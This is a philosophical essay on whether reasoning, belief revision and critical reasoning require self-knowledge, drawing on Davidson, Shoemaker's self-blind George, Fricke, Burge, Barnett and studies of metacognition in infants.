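# Whether higher cognition requires self-knowledge and self-awareness

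## The question and its terms

People who can reason can usually also say what they believe and why. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether reasoning depends on that ability or the two merely occur together in humans. Higher cognition covers inference, planning, revising beliefs and evaluating reasons, as opposed to perception, reflex and simple association. Self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, above all of what one believes, wants and intends, and why.

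A woman believes her key is in the kitchen drawer. She opens the drawer, doesn't find it, and concludes that it must be in her coat. Did she have to know she held the first belief in order to give it up?

We can easily describe what she did as reasoning that required no self-knowledge. The key was in the drawer or in the coat; it is not in the drawer; so it is in the coat. None of these steps is about her. But she may also have noticed that she had been wrong, wondered why she had felt so sure, and decided that the memory she was relying on was yesterday's. Those thoughts are about her own beliefs, and she could not have had them without some knowledge of what she believed.

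Davidson drew the same distinction in *Rational Animals* (1982), using the example of believing he has a coin in his pocket and finding that he does not. Surprise requires more than losing that belief, because a surprised person (unlike one who is merely startled) notices a contrast between what she believed and what she now believes, and to notice this is to have a belief about a belief. Davidson then argued that nobody could have beliefs at all without being open to such surprises. He did not hold that a thinker must be aware of each belief as she has it. So even on his view, the woman may have had no thought about herself on this occasion, provided that she is capable of such thoughts. A creature that changed its mind but could never reflect on having done so would count against his view.

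The four activities that make up higher cognition differ in how closely they are tied to self-knowledge. Inference and revision can apparently be about nothing more than ordinary objects, such as keys and coats. Planning is less clear, because DeGrazia, in *Animal Self-Awareness*, finds it incoherent that someone could have a conscious intention without recognising it as one. The evaluation of reasons has the closest tie, at least in the form that the philosopher Tyler Burge calls critical reasoning, since a person who asks whether her grounds are good seems to think of them as her own. An argument that evaluating reasons requires self-knowledge may therefore fail for the other three activities.

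### Four kinds of self-awareness

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Awareness*, a review of research on artificial systems, "Self-awareness is widely regarded as a hallmark of higher-order cognition." They say the word covers agency, ownership of one's body, self-recognition, the sense of hunger and pain, the limits of one's knowledge, and memory of one's own past. Anyone testing the hallmark claim must first choose among these. Answering this report's question requires separating four kinds of self-awareness.

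Awareness of one's body comes through sensation, posture and movement, and DeGrazia (2012), in *Self-awareness in animals*, calls it the most primitive type of self-awareness. It can go wrong on its own. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on self-consciousness describes the rubber-hand illusion, in which an experimenter hides a person's hand and strokes it with a brush while stroking a visible rubber hand at the same time. People report feeling the touch on the rubber hand. They are mistaken about where their body ends, but the set-up gives no reason to expect them to become worse at logic.

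Recognition of oneself as an object is the capacity behind thoughts like "that's me". The psychologist Gordon Gallup tested for it in 1970 by putting a red mark on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees, where they could find it only with a mirror. Once awake and in front of the mirror, they touched and rubbed the mark. Human infants typically begin to do this between 18 and 24 months. Boyle argues in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification* that success requires more than bodily awareness, because the animal has to identify the figure in the mirror as itself and could get this wrong, but that it does not require awareness of one's own psychology. The encyclopedia's example of Oedipus shows that someone can also be aware of their own beliefs without identifying themselves. Oedipus knew that the killer of Laius would meet a terrible fate long before he knew that he himself would.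 He knew what he believed about the killer and could draw conclusions from it, but did not realise that he was the killer.

Self-knowledge in the strict sense is knowledge of one's own attitudes, and most of the dispute is about this kind. DeGrazia distinguishes being in a state from being aware that one is in it, and self-knowledge requires the awareness. People often get such knowledge by introspection, a way of learning about one's own current mental states that outside observers cannot use. But they may sometimes infer it from their behavior. The woman could notice that she had walked straight to the drawer and conclude, as a bystander might, that she had believed the key was there. Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, use "introspection" broadly enough to include this kind of self-interpretation, provided the system can use the result to control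 what it is doing. On the narrower usage, proving that reasoning needs self-knowledge would not prove that it needs introspection.

Another term is conscious experience, the fact that being in a state feels like something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*, the most basic self-consciousness is present whenever someone lives through an experience, before any reflection on it. If that counts as self-awareness, every conscious thinker has it by definition, and the question becomes a different one, whether higher cognition must be conscious. A newborn, in DeGrazia's example, might feel pain without being aware that she is in pain, and so have experience without self-knowledge. The word "awareness" can also be used without implying experience. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) applies it to machines, where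 it means only the ability to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal.

An answer for one of these kinds does not carry over to the others. Suppose that planning a route requires information about where one's own body is. Planning a route would then require a form of bodily awareness, but it might not require knowing that one has a plan.

### Monitoring and metarepresentation

Another distinction within self-knowledge is between metacognition and metarepresentation. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes, for example by judging how likely one's answer is to be right. Metarepresentation is the representation of a mental state as a mental state, as in the thought "I believe it is raining". Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, argues that much of metacognition is not metarepresentation,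 although many psychologists have assumed that it is.

Her case rests largely on work by the psychologist Asher Koriat on how people judge whether they will remember something. The judgment depends mostly on how many alternatives the question brings to mind, how long an answer takes to start coming and how long the whole effort lasts, and hardly on what the memory is about. These features of the processing produce a feeling of ease or difficulty, which guides the decision to answer, keep searching or give up. Past successes and failures set the level of ease at which a person goes ahead. This process doesn't require the concept of a memory or of a belief. The woman with the key might slow down at the drawer because the location came to mind slowly, without ever thinking that she is unsure.

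A study of infants by Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider, which Proust reports, illustrates this. An experimenter hid a toy in one of two boxes in front of children aged 12 and 18 months, drew a curtain for a varying time, and then let them point to a box. The toy was in a pocket that they could not reach, so the experimenters could measure how long each child kept searching. Persistence depended on whether the child had pointed correctly as well as on the length of the delay, which would not be expected if it depended only on a fading memory. Something in these infants tracked the quality of their own choice, years before children can reliably say what they know.

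Proust (2007), in *Metacognition and metarepresentation*, distinguishes metarepresentation from signal-based monitoring. Metarepresentation is recursive without limit (one can believe that one believes that one believes), and its products can be used in inferences on any subject. Signal-based monitoring has neither property. It is causally tied to the activity it monitors, and an agent gets it only by engaging in that activity.

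Whether such monitoring is self-knowledge depends on how one reads "knowledge of a mental state". The signal carries information about a mental state, but the creature need not represent it as a mental state, a distinction that Kammerer and Frankish build into their definition of introspection. It seems best to treat monitoring as a separate candidate, because even if reasoning needs a signal of uncertainty, it does not follow that a reasoner must know what it believes.

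### Five strengths of the claim

The claim that reasoning requires self-knowledge has versions of very different strength. People who reject every version still have to explain why reasoning and self-knowledge go together in human beings. This gives five positions.

| Position | What it holds | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutive requirement | Having self-knowledge is part of what it is to reason | A coherent case of a reasoner without self-knowledge, even one that nobody could build |
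| Requirement of any workable design | Nothing with limited time, memory and information can reason well without self-knowledge | A working system, natural or artificial, that does |
| Requirement of brains like ours | Other designs might manage without it, but human brains cannot | A person who reasons normally and lacks self-knowledge |
| Useful but dispensable | Self-knowledge improves reasoning, which can go on without it | Reasoning that is no worse without self-knowledge, or that stops altogether |
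| Incidental co-occurrence | The two share a cause or a history, and neither contributes to the other | Reasoning that gets better or worse when self-knowledge changes and nothing else does |

The constitutive requirement, that self-knowledge is part of what reasoning is, implies the design requirement, that no workable design can lack it. The design requirement in turn implies that human brains cannot lack it. One person who reasoned normally without any self-knowledge would therefore refute all three requirements. A computer program that did so would refute the constitutive and design requirements but not the claim about human brains. A thought experiment, such as the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's imagined case of self-blindness, can challenge only the constitutive requirement.

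Davidson's argument is constitutive, as is Immanuel Kant's claim that the "I think" must be able to accompany all one's representations. Davidson argues that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), replied that "the concept of belief" can mean several things. In a demanding sense, having the concept requires understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, which many developmental psychologists think children come to understand at about the age of four. But children of two and three already tell people where they think a ball is, so in this sense they have beliefs before they have the concept. In a less demanding sense, one has the concept if one understands that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies follows Davidson in treating surprise as the sign of this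 understanding, and she finds surprise in infants. Five-month-olds who have watched two toys go behind a screen look longer when the screen drops and there is only one.

She argues against the link to language, and the infants count against it if their long looks show surprise rather than what Davidson would call being startled. They don't count against the link between belief and the concept of belief, but only because that concept is now so minimal that a five-month-old has it. A creature with only this minimal concept might still be unable to tell which beliefs it holds.

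A constitutive claim is hard to refute by example because its defender can always deny that the example reasons. Kammerer and Frankish, who map the forms that introspection could take, start from a "minimal mind" with perceptions, beliefs and desires but no introspection. They stipulate this mind and do not argue that it is possible. A follower of Davidson could answer that such a system has no beliefs, just as a heat-seeking missile has none, even though an onlooker who doesn't know how the missile works might naturally explain its path by what it "wants". This reply is fair unless the only ground for denying that something reasons is that it lacks self-knowledge. We therefore need a test of reasoning that does not mention self-knowledge, namely whether the system draws the right conclusions, drops beliefs that the evidence counts against, and adjusts its plans, over a wide range of problems.

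The design requirement belongs more to engineering. Meertens and colleagues put the general question for artificial systems as "What needs to be there for the system to do x?", and here x is reasoning. Imagining a thinker with unlimited memory does not answer that question. Incidental co-occurrence might come about through language. Suppose that language gives people the concept of belief, as Davidson thought, and separately lets them keep long plans in order. Self-knowledge and planning would then occur together in every speaker, though neither contributed to the other.

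### What a dissociation can show

A dissociation is a case in which one capacity is present or intact while the other is absent or impaired. Reasoning without self-knowledge counts against the claim that reasoning requires self-knowledge. Self-knowledge without reasoning counts against the reverse claim, that self-knowledge requires reasoning, but not against the first, because something necessary for reasoning may not be sufficient for it. The reverse claim has some theoretical support. On some theories, people learn their own minds by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others, which would make self-knowledge a product of reasoning and explain why the two occur together. Showing that neither capacity needs the other therefore takes findings in both directions.

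An experiment that Markus Paulus, Proust and Beate Sodian published in 2013 shows that the inference needs care. Children of three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects, then had to pick the right partner for each animal from four options. After each choice they rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings did not differ between pairs they remembered and pairs they did not, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had chosen correctly. Proust takes this as a dissociation between monitoring and the attribution of knowledge to oneself. An earlier study of three- to five-year-olds had found that the two went together, but the experimenters had first taught those children which words to use for feeling unsure.

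The result is good evidence about monitoring but little evidence about higher cognition, because remembering which object goes with which animal is not reasoning. The ratings may also understate what the children knew, since a child can notice a feeling but fail to report it on a scale. Both problems also arise with adults. A patient who cannot report her beliefs may still know what they are, and one who has lost the ability to know them may reason using habits she formed while she had it. In the second case, self-knowledge could still be necessary for learning to reason, though not for continuing to do so.

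Evidence from human beings alone cannot settle the question. Healthy adults have both capacities, as we would expect under any of the five positions. Illness usually removes only part of a person's self-knowledge, and an injury that also harms reasoning may have damaged one shared system or two neighbouring ones. Even if we never found a person with one capacity but not the other, that would fit the claim about brains as well as the two stronger claims. People's own accounts add another difficulty. *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?* (2003) points out that a species with a theory of mind can redescribe its signal-based monitoring in mental terms. The woman who slowed down at the drawer will say that she doubted her belief, whether or not any thought about a belief guided her hand. Animals do not give such accounts, and an engineer can remove whatever represents a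 program's own states and run the program on the same problems again.

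## Arguments that revising beliefs requires knowing them

A woman who believes her key is in a drawer gives up that belief when she finds the drawer empty. Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1988 that people cannot rationally revise their beliefs without knowing that they have them. In *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*, Fricke (2018) quotes and answers Shoemaker's four arguments for this claim in turn.

1. To deliberate is to review one's own beliefs, desires and intentions. Nobody can review attitudes she is unaware of having. So anyone who deliberates must be aware of her own attitudes.
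2. Suppose someone believes P, believes that if P then Q, and meets evidence that Q is false. P, "if P then Q" and "not Q" cannot all be true. But an inconsistent set of propositions is a problem only for someone who accepts them. So to see that she has a problem, she must be aware that she believes these propositions, is disposed to believe them or has some initial reason to.
3. Suppose she notices the inconsistency but has no idea what she believes. Then she cannot suspect that one of her beliefs is wrong, or set out to test it. She would have to think that the facts themselves were inconsistent, which is incoherent.
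4. Suppose people deliberated without knowing their own beliefs and desires. Deliberation would then be a battle between those attitudes, with the person as the battleground. But deliberation is something a person does, and not something that merely happens in her.

### Noticing an inconsistency

Suppose a tourist believes that it is Tuesday and that if it is Tuesday, the museum is open. She then finds the doors locked, which is evidence that the museum is closed. According to Shoemaker, she can recognize that she has a conflict to resolve only if she is aware that she holds these beliefs and has evidence that conflicts with them.

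According to Fricke, the inconsistency is a problem for the tourist only if she believes the propositions, but it does not follow that she must know she believes them to recognise the problem. Similarly, a figure is a circle only if all its points are the same distance from a centre, but someone can recognise a circle by comparing it with a sample, without knowing anything about distances from a centre. Fricke allows that a more charitable reading of Shoemaker may be possible.

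He also explains that the tourist could manage by noticing that there are good reasons for taking each proposition to be true, and that they cannot all be true. The hotel calendar showed Tuesday, the guidebook lists Tuesday as an opening day, and the doors are locked. So the calendar may be wrong, or the guidebook, or she may be at the wrong entrance. These thoughts are about the calendar, the guidebook and the entrance rather than her own beliefs. Shoemaker's wording allows for them, since he accepts that being aware of an initial reason to believe something is enough. Fricke points out that knowing one has a reason to believe something is not the same as knowing that one believes it.

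This seems right for this example, but it helps that the tourist remembers why she believes it is Tuesday. People have forgotten where they learned most of what they believe. If she had no idea why she took it to be Tuesday, she could not identify the calendar as a possible source of error. She could still ask whether it really is Tuesday, though, which is a question about the day. She needs the proposition to come to mind as something open to doubt, and it can do so without her thinking of it as one of her beliefs.

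The same point answers the claim that she would have to think the facts inconsistent. She can simply become unsure which day it is. Fricke's own example is a dog that hears its food bag rustle and then gets no food. We do not suppose that the dog thinks the facts are contradictory, and we do not have to credit it with knowledge of its own beliefs either. He treats the key in the drawer the same way, as a case where a new belief replaces the old one.

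Fricke admits that he does not know why the old belief disappears, and says only that belief formation usually works this way. That may be enough to explain the key case, because seeing the empty drawer directly contradicts the belief. The tourist's case is harder because the locked doors contradict neither of her two beliefs on its own. She has to choose which to give up, and a mechanism that only replaced contradicted beliefs would not determine which one. To explain her choice, Fricke has to rely on his other suggestion, that she weighs her reasons for each proposition.

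### Automatic revision and deliberate inquiry

Fricke argues against the idea that people can revise only what they know they have. He first points out that the body regulates its pulse, blood sugar and muscle tension without the person's awareness, but this comparison shows little because nobody regards regulating a pulse as reasoning. His better example is a man who means to go for a walk, notices that it has started to hail and decides to stay in. The man has changed both a belief and an intention without ascribing either to himself. Fricke thinks cats and dogs can do this too, but that claim needs experimental support.

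Shoemaker conceded in several later papers that some rational revision happens automatically. But he insisted that in other cases a person has to investigate a question by running experiments, collecting data or starting a line of reasoning, and that she needs to know what she believes to do this. This narrower claim no longer covers the man in the hail.

Fricke agrees that scientists work with explicit knowledge of what they are trying to find out, what they already accept and which theories they are considering, but he doubts that every investigation requires this. He also observes that scientists keep much of this knowledge in notes and publications, where anyone can read it. Philosophers who discuss self-knowledge usually mean introspection, which they take to be less open to error than our knowledge of other minds. A researcher who checks her notebook to see which hypotheses she has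 ruled out is learning about her own views much as a colleague would.

Deliberate inquiry seems to require some record of what one accepts. Someone who wants to test the assumptions behind a conclusion has to know what the conclusion rests on, and belief-revision programs store such dependencies explicitly. But inquiry may not require introspection, because having a list of which claims support which is different from knowing that one believes them. Shoemaker would have to show that an investigator needs more than the list.

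Shoemaker's remaining argument is from agency, though he remarked that it would take more argument to show that being an agent in deliberation involves self-knowledge. Fricke is not convinced that the battleground picture is so wrong. He thinks we can deliberately turn our attention to the facts and to what supports what, but the insight that changes our mind comes to us, much as a perception does. He accepts that, on this view, praising or blaming someone for how she deliberates would be like praising or blaming her for what she manages to see. Philosophers who find that unacceptable, above all Tyler Burge, have developed the argument from agency much further.

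### The case of George

Shoemaker also argued for his conclusion using a condition he called self-blindness. A self-blind person is as rational and intelligent as anyone else. She has the concepts of belief, desire and intention and can wonder whether she believes that it is raining. But she can find out only the way other people would, for instance by observing what she does. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, explain why the condition matters. Blind people lack a mechanism for detecting things around them and are no less rational for it. If we know our own minds through an inner sense, that sense could also fail and leave reason intact. Shoemaker argued that self-blindness is impossible.

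His argument uses a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed. It would be absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". Yet the statement is not a contradiction, and it is often true of people who have not looked outside.

George, an imaginary self-blind man, is rational, so he sees the absurdity of such statements and avoids them. He also understands what belief is, so he knows to answer "Do you believe that it's raining?" exactly as he would answer "Is it raining?" He can even say "I believe the keys are in my office" when he only has a hunch (Parrott 2017, *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*). Nothing George says or does would then reveal his condition. But if self-blind people were indistinguishable from everyone else, we could not rule out that self-blindness was the normal human state. Shoemaker thought this absurd and concluded that nobody could be self-blind.

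Because George has the concept of belief, the argument does not apply to reasoners that lack it, as many animals and young infants may. At most, it shows that a rational thinker who can ask what she believes can also know the answer.

Even so, critics have attacked both halves. Some grant that George would behave normally but deny that this shows anything about his knowledge. Byrne and Paul suggest that Shoemaker may only have described a way of faking self-knowledge. Similarly, people with red-green colour blindness use other cues to apply the word "red", so successfully that nobody discovered the condition until 1798. Amy Kind, in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003), objects that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. Even if George knew his beliefs, he might not know them by introspection.

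Shoemaker answered the charge of fakery by appealing to evolution. People have a capacity for self-knowledge, and he thought it would be bizarre for natural selection to have added one that made no difference to behaviour. Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox* (2021), has some sympathy with this argument but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks self-blind people are possible and would behave differently from the rest of us.

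Shoemaker considered a case in which George has good evidence that it is raining, but his behaviour suggests that he does not believe it. The Moorean statement "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" would then look well supported to George, and his puzzlement would reveal that he lacks the ordinary way of knowing his own beliefs. Shoemaker argued that the case is impossible, because the evidence about what George believes has to include George's evidence about the weather. If his evidence about the weather clearly indicates rain, the evidence as a whole cannot clearly indicate that he doesn't believe it is raining.

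Byrne and Paul test this reply with an example. The cat has come in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, but I am going out without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. The evidence indicates rain, and my behaviour indicates that I don't believe it. Shoemaker wants me to add the fact that I have the evidence of the cat. But having that evidence involves believing that the cat came in wet, so to add this fact I would have to know that I believe it. We cannot assume that a self-blind person has such knowledge, so the reply seems to assume what Shoemaker set out to prove.

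Barnett illustrates the conflict of evidence with an exam. George must mark statements as true in permanent ink or leave them blank. The first is "I, George, do not believe (right now) that it will rain". He has strong meteorological evidence of rain and believes that it will rain, but he left his umbrella at home, which suggests to him that he doesn't believe it. He marks the statement as true. Later he reaches "It will rain" and marks that as true as well. He acts on his evidence at each step and never asserts the absurd conjunction, but he gets the first answer wrong, where a self-aware person would get it right.

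In Barnett's other example, a vendor offers George an umbrella that opens only if the renter did not believe, when renting it, that it would rain. George may well rent it. Someone who knew that she expected rain would know that the umbrella was useless to her.

If Barnett is right about George, self-knowledge is useful to a reasoner but not necessary, because George's only mistakes concern questions whose answers depend on his own beliefs. Barnett acknowledges that the story has led to no obvious contradiction, but that this does not prove self-blindness is possible.

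George could also solve his problem by asking himself, on reading the first exam statement, whether it will rain. If he finds that his answer is yes, he can conclude that he believes it will. Alex Byrne has proposed that people ordinarily learn what they believe in this way, by following the rule "If p, believe that you believe that p". Fricke thinks the proposal promising but discusses two objections. Matthew Boyle calls the inference mad, since the fact that it is raining is no evidence that any particular person believes it. Brie Gertler objects that someone who follows the rule may form a new belief about the weather when she wanted to find out what she already believed.

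If the rule works, no rational person with the concept of belief need be self-blind, and Shoemaker's conclusion is close to the truth. But George would have self-knowledge because he could reason, and he would not have needed it to reason about the rain.

### Why self-blindness might be impossible

Parrott is inclined to agree with Shoemaker that self-blindness is impossible, but he disputes Shoemaker's inference that a belief and the belief that one has it are not wholly separate states. He replies that two properties can be independent even though a certain kind of individual cannot have one without the other, for example because the second is essential to that kind of individual. So self-blindness might be impossible because of the nature of rational subjects rather than the nature of belief.

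He supports this with an account of why rational subjects need first-person access to their beliefs. Suppose a woman notices that she checks her locks more than she used to, walks fast and keeps glancing over her shoulder, and concludes that she believes her neighbourhood is unsafe. Her behaviour is good evidence that she believes this, but not that the neighbourhood is unsafe. If she learned about all her beliefs in this way, she would have to leave open that any of them might not depend on her reasons for it. But a rational person who ascribes a belief to herself takes it to rest on adequate reasons, even if she has forgotten what they are. She must therefore have some way of knowing her beliefs other than by observing her behaviour.

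Parrott then imagines that the neighbourhood improves over several years. If asked whether it is unsafe, he would now say no. Yet he still glances over his shoulder and fits extra locks, and it seems possible that he still believes it is unsafe, even though this belief is now irrational by his own standards. Parrott infers that what a person is disposed to judge about the reasons for a belief affects whether the belief is rational, but not whether the person has it.

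His account is about people who can consciously ascribe beliefs to themselves. It gives no reason to think that revising beliefs well requires this ability. It is also consistent with people being ignorant of particular beliefs or mistaken about them, as Parrott was before he noticed his own nervousness.

Shoemaker later took a bolder position. In *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2012), he maintains that believing something and believing that one believes it are constitutively related, though only for "available" beliefs. These are beliefs that the person is ready to assent to, use as premises and act on. The restriction allows for forgotten and buried beliefs that their owners know nothing about. But people reason from available beliefs, so on this view self-ascription accompanies all ordinary reasoning. The tourist is a difficulty for it because her belief that it is Tuesday is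 available in all three respects, yet we could describe how she used that belief without mentioning any belief about it.

### Is self-knowledge a rule of rationality?

If rationality explains why people know their own beliefs, perhaps self-knowledge is one of the things that rationality demands, as it demands consistency. Barnett considers three such demands, of decreasing strength:

- If you believe p, you know that you believe p.
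- If you believe p, you believe that you believe p.
- If you believe p, you do not believe that you don't believe p.

The last forbids only a certain kind of mistake. Someone who had never given a thought to her own beliefs would comply with it.

A common objection to the two stronger demands is that they require infinitely many beliefs, since whoever believes p must believe that she believes it, then believe that she believes that, and so on. Barnett does not rely on this objection, because the rule that one should believe whatever follows logically from one's beliefs also requires infinitely many beliefs. Most philosophers would rather adjust that rule than conclude that logic has nothing to do with rationality. Barnett instead asks whether Moore's paradox supports any of the three demands, as many philosophers have thought it does.

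Defenders of self-knowledge requirements usually reason from assertion to belief. It is irrational to assert "It will rain, but I don't believe it will", so presumably it is irrational to believe it too. In that case it must also be irrational to believe both halves, which yields the weakest requirement, that a rational person not believe something while believing that she doesn't believe it. According to Barnett, one defender, Smithies, goes further and argues that even "It will rain, but maybe I don't believe it will" seems irrational. If so, a rational person who believes it will rain cannot leave open whether she believes it, which supports the requirement that she believe that she believes it.

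Smithies also argues that Moorean beliefs are irrational. Anyone who believed "It will rain, but I don't believe it will" would believe the first half, which would make the second half false. A rational person can see this in advance, and she should not believe something when she can see that believing it would make it false.

Barnett rejects the last step because he thinks it confuses whether a claim is true with whether to cause oneself to believe it. His example is Sylvie, who knows an Oracle whose predictions have always come true. The Oracle predicts that Sylvie will not just now come to believe any new conjunctions (claims of the form "A and B"). She knows that the Oracle made this prediction, and she has excellent grounds for thinking it true. Those two claims entail the conjunction that the Oracle made the prediction and the prediction is true. If she comes to believe this new conjunction,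 the prediction is false. She would therefore be foolish to press a button that gave her the belief, but she is only considering whether the conjunction is true, and everything she knows supports it. Barnett concludes that, for a moment, rationality requires her to believe it.

He concedes that the case is tricky, and a reader may prefer to say that Sylvie should accept each half but refuse to put them together. This answer creates a problem for anyone who wants to use Moore's paradox. A self-blind person could then believe that it will rain, believe that she doesn't believe it, and refuse to put the two together. She would be wrong about her own mind without having a Moorean belief, so the irrationality of Moorean beliefs would not show that her mistake was irrational.

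Others might argue that Moorean beliefs must be irrational because this best explains why Moorean assertions are. Barnett offers a different explanation, using another exam as an example. Rachael believes, on strong evidence, that she is extremely risk-averse. The exam carries a heavy penalty for marking a false statement as true, and one of the statements is "I, Rachael, am extremely risk-averse". An extremely risk-averse person would leave it blank, so Rachael's marking it as true would be evidence that it is false. She therefore shouldn't mark it, even though she believes it. According to Barnett, Moorean assertions have the same defect. A person who asserts "It will rain, but I don't believe it will" gives evidence that she does believe it will rain. This makes the assertion self-undermining whether or not the corresponding belief is irrational.

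I find this part of Barnett's case persuasive, but Smithies does not depend entirely on Moore's paradox.

His theory of introspection extends Christopher Peacocke's idea that being in pain gives a person a reason to believe that she is in pain, without any observation or inference. If having a belief likewise gives a person a reason to think that she has it, then George has a reason to think that he expects rain, even if his missing umbrella suggests that he doesn't. He would be less than fully rational to ignore that reason. This is compatible with Barnett's conclusion. He argues that a demand for self-knowledge does not follow from familiar demands such as consistency, so anyone who wants to add it must defend it separately.

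Even if Smithies is right, the demand is part of an ideal of rationality, and people reason without meeting such ideals. Nearly everyone, for example, has some inconsistent beliefs. A person ignorant of her own beliefs might likewise fall short of the ideal but still draw sound conclusions and drop beliefs that the evidence counts against.

### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson's argument from surprise would close this gap if it worked, because it concerns what it takes to have beliefs at all. It starts from the premise that nobody can have just one belief. To believe that a cat went up an oak tree, one needs many other beliefs about cats and trees. Davidson thought that anyone with all these beliefs must be open to surprise about some things, and so must have the concept of belief.

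Davidson discussed an example of Donald Weiss's that shows the importance of surprise to this argument. Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet, hatches on Earth and grows up alone and without language. He heats a piece of shiny metal and tries to hammer it flat, but it will not give. He tries again, paces about, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson thought Weiss's description begged the question, but he agreed that if Arthur really was surprised, he had reflective thoughts.

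Yet one could describe Arthur as Fricke describes the man with the key. He expected the metal to soften, and when it did not, he worked out that it needed more heat. Davidson can accept this description provided that Arthur is capable of noticing that he was wrong, but his argument is weakest here. Having a belief does seem to involve the possibility of changing one's mind. But surprise requires more than that, and Davidson asserts more than he argues that every believer must be capable of it.

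Roskies raises the main objection to this step. She distinguishes a sense of "the concept of belief" between the demanding and minimal ones, namely the ability to attribute representational states to oneself and others. This is the sense that matters for self-knowledge, and she finds no clear argument that having beliefs requires being able to think of oneself as a believer. Belief seems to come first, since a creature could not have beliefs about its beliefs unless it could have beliefs.

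Infants' surprise also does not show that they have this intermediate concept. Roskies suggests that a child without language could form an image of what is behind the screen, compare it with what she sees when the screen drops, and trust her eyes over the image. This is enough for the child to detect and correct an error without representing the image as something she believed.

Davidson could reply that one can come first in this sense even if both are acquired together. He held that beliefs, desires and intentions come only as a set, and the set might include the ability to think about beliefs. But he would need a reason to include it, and his reason was that a believer must grasp the difference between what she believes and what is the case. He thought people acquire that grasp by communicating about objects they can both perceive, though he admitted that he did not know how to show that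 this was the only way. Roskies doubts that communication could be the source, because a child must already regard the other person as part of the world outside her before they can compare their responses to that world.

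## Arguments that critical reasoning requires self-consciousness

A juror believes the defendant is guilty, then realises that her belief rests entirely on one witness, who could not have seen what he described, and she gives up the belief. Tyler Burge argued in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996) that nobody could reason like this without knowing their own beliefs, and that not all of this knowledge could come from self-observation.

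While Shoemaker's arguments were about the rational revision of beliefs in general, Burge's is about critical reasoning, which he defines as reasoning "guided by an appreciation, use, and assessment of reasons and reasoning as such". Sorgiovanni (2019) explains in *The Agential Point of View* that all reasoning responds to reasons, but that a critical reasoner must also be able to think of them as reasons, evaluate them, and assess her own reasoning accordingly.

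Burge thinks that someone who assessed other people's reasoning but never her own would not be a critical reasoner, because her assessments involve commitments too. Suppose she judges that a friend who believes that it is Tuesday and that the museum opens on Tuesdays ought to conclude that the museum is open. She is relying on a view about what follows from what, and to reason critically, she must be inclined to ask whether that view is also right.

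### Why observing oneself might not be enough

Burge distinguishes the perspective from which the juror reviews her belief from the perspective under review. If she reasonably concludes that her belief rests on bad reasoning, that normally makes it reasonable for her, without any further premise, to give up the belief or look for better grounds. Burge takes this immediate connection to be part of what critical reasoning is.

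Now suppose she reviews another juror's belief. She concludes from his remarks that he too relies on the witness, and that his belief is therefore unreasonable. Her conclusion may be false even if her evidence about him is good, because he may have been relying on the fingerprints. In that case he has no reason to change his mind. Her assessment applies to his belief only if she is right about what he believes and why.

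If people knew their own attitudes only by observation, the juror would know her own beliefs only in the way she knows her colleague's, and her view of them could be reasonable and yet false. Burge calls a mistake like this, which is nobody's fault, a brute error. Perception is open to brute errors because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains, manipulated light can mislead someone whose eyes are working perfectly. If the juror could make brute errors about her own beliefs, she would need an extra premise, that she had observed herself correctly, before her verdict on them gave her any reason to change them. Burge concludes that critical reasoners know some of their attitudes in a way that rules out brute error. They can still be wrong about themselves through carelessness, malfunction or irrationality.

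Critical reasoning requires some self-knowledge almost by definition, at least when the reasoning under review is one's own. The disputed claim is that some of this knowledge must come from a source other than observation.

Brie Gertler disputes Burge's view that critical reasoning requires knowing one's beliefs other than by observation. She describes two jurors who both realise that their evidence of guilt is very weak. One finds that he still believes the defendant is guilty, and has to work to get rid of the belief, for example by repeatedly imagining the defendant doing what he says he was doing at the time. The other loses her belief as soon as she sees how weak the evidence is. Burge would say that only the second is reasoning critically. But according to Gertler, the difference lies in how the jurors' reasons affect their beliefs, and doesn't depend on how they know what they believe.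 The second juror could have learned of her belief by observation and still lost it immediately.

Sorgiovanni replies that this is the wrong kind of immediacy. The juror's verdict may lead her directly to drop her belief, but if she could be wrong about what she believes, the verdict need not give her a good reason to drop it. But suppose he judges, purely from his own behaviour, that he believes someone has wronged him. He can think of nothing the person has done, so he concludes that the belief is unreasonable. Sorgiovanni accepts that this is critical reasoning, even though his judgment about what he believes could be false.

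Sorgiovanni reads Burge as relying on the norm that if you reasonably judge that it is reasonable to believe something, you ought to believe it. There is no such norm between people, since one person's verdict does not oblige another to change her mind. Sorgiovanni argues that the norm applies within a person only if her review of her beliefs and the beliefs themselves belong to a single point of view. He thinks they would not belong to a single point of view if her judgments about her own beliefs could be reasonable but false.

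On this reading, someone who knew her beliefs only by observation could still assess her reasons, reach a verdict and change her mind. She would make mistakes when she misread herself, but her other conclusions could be as good as anyone's. She would have no guarantee that her verdicts applied to her own beliefs, which might make her a divided thinker, but she would still be able to reason.

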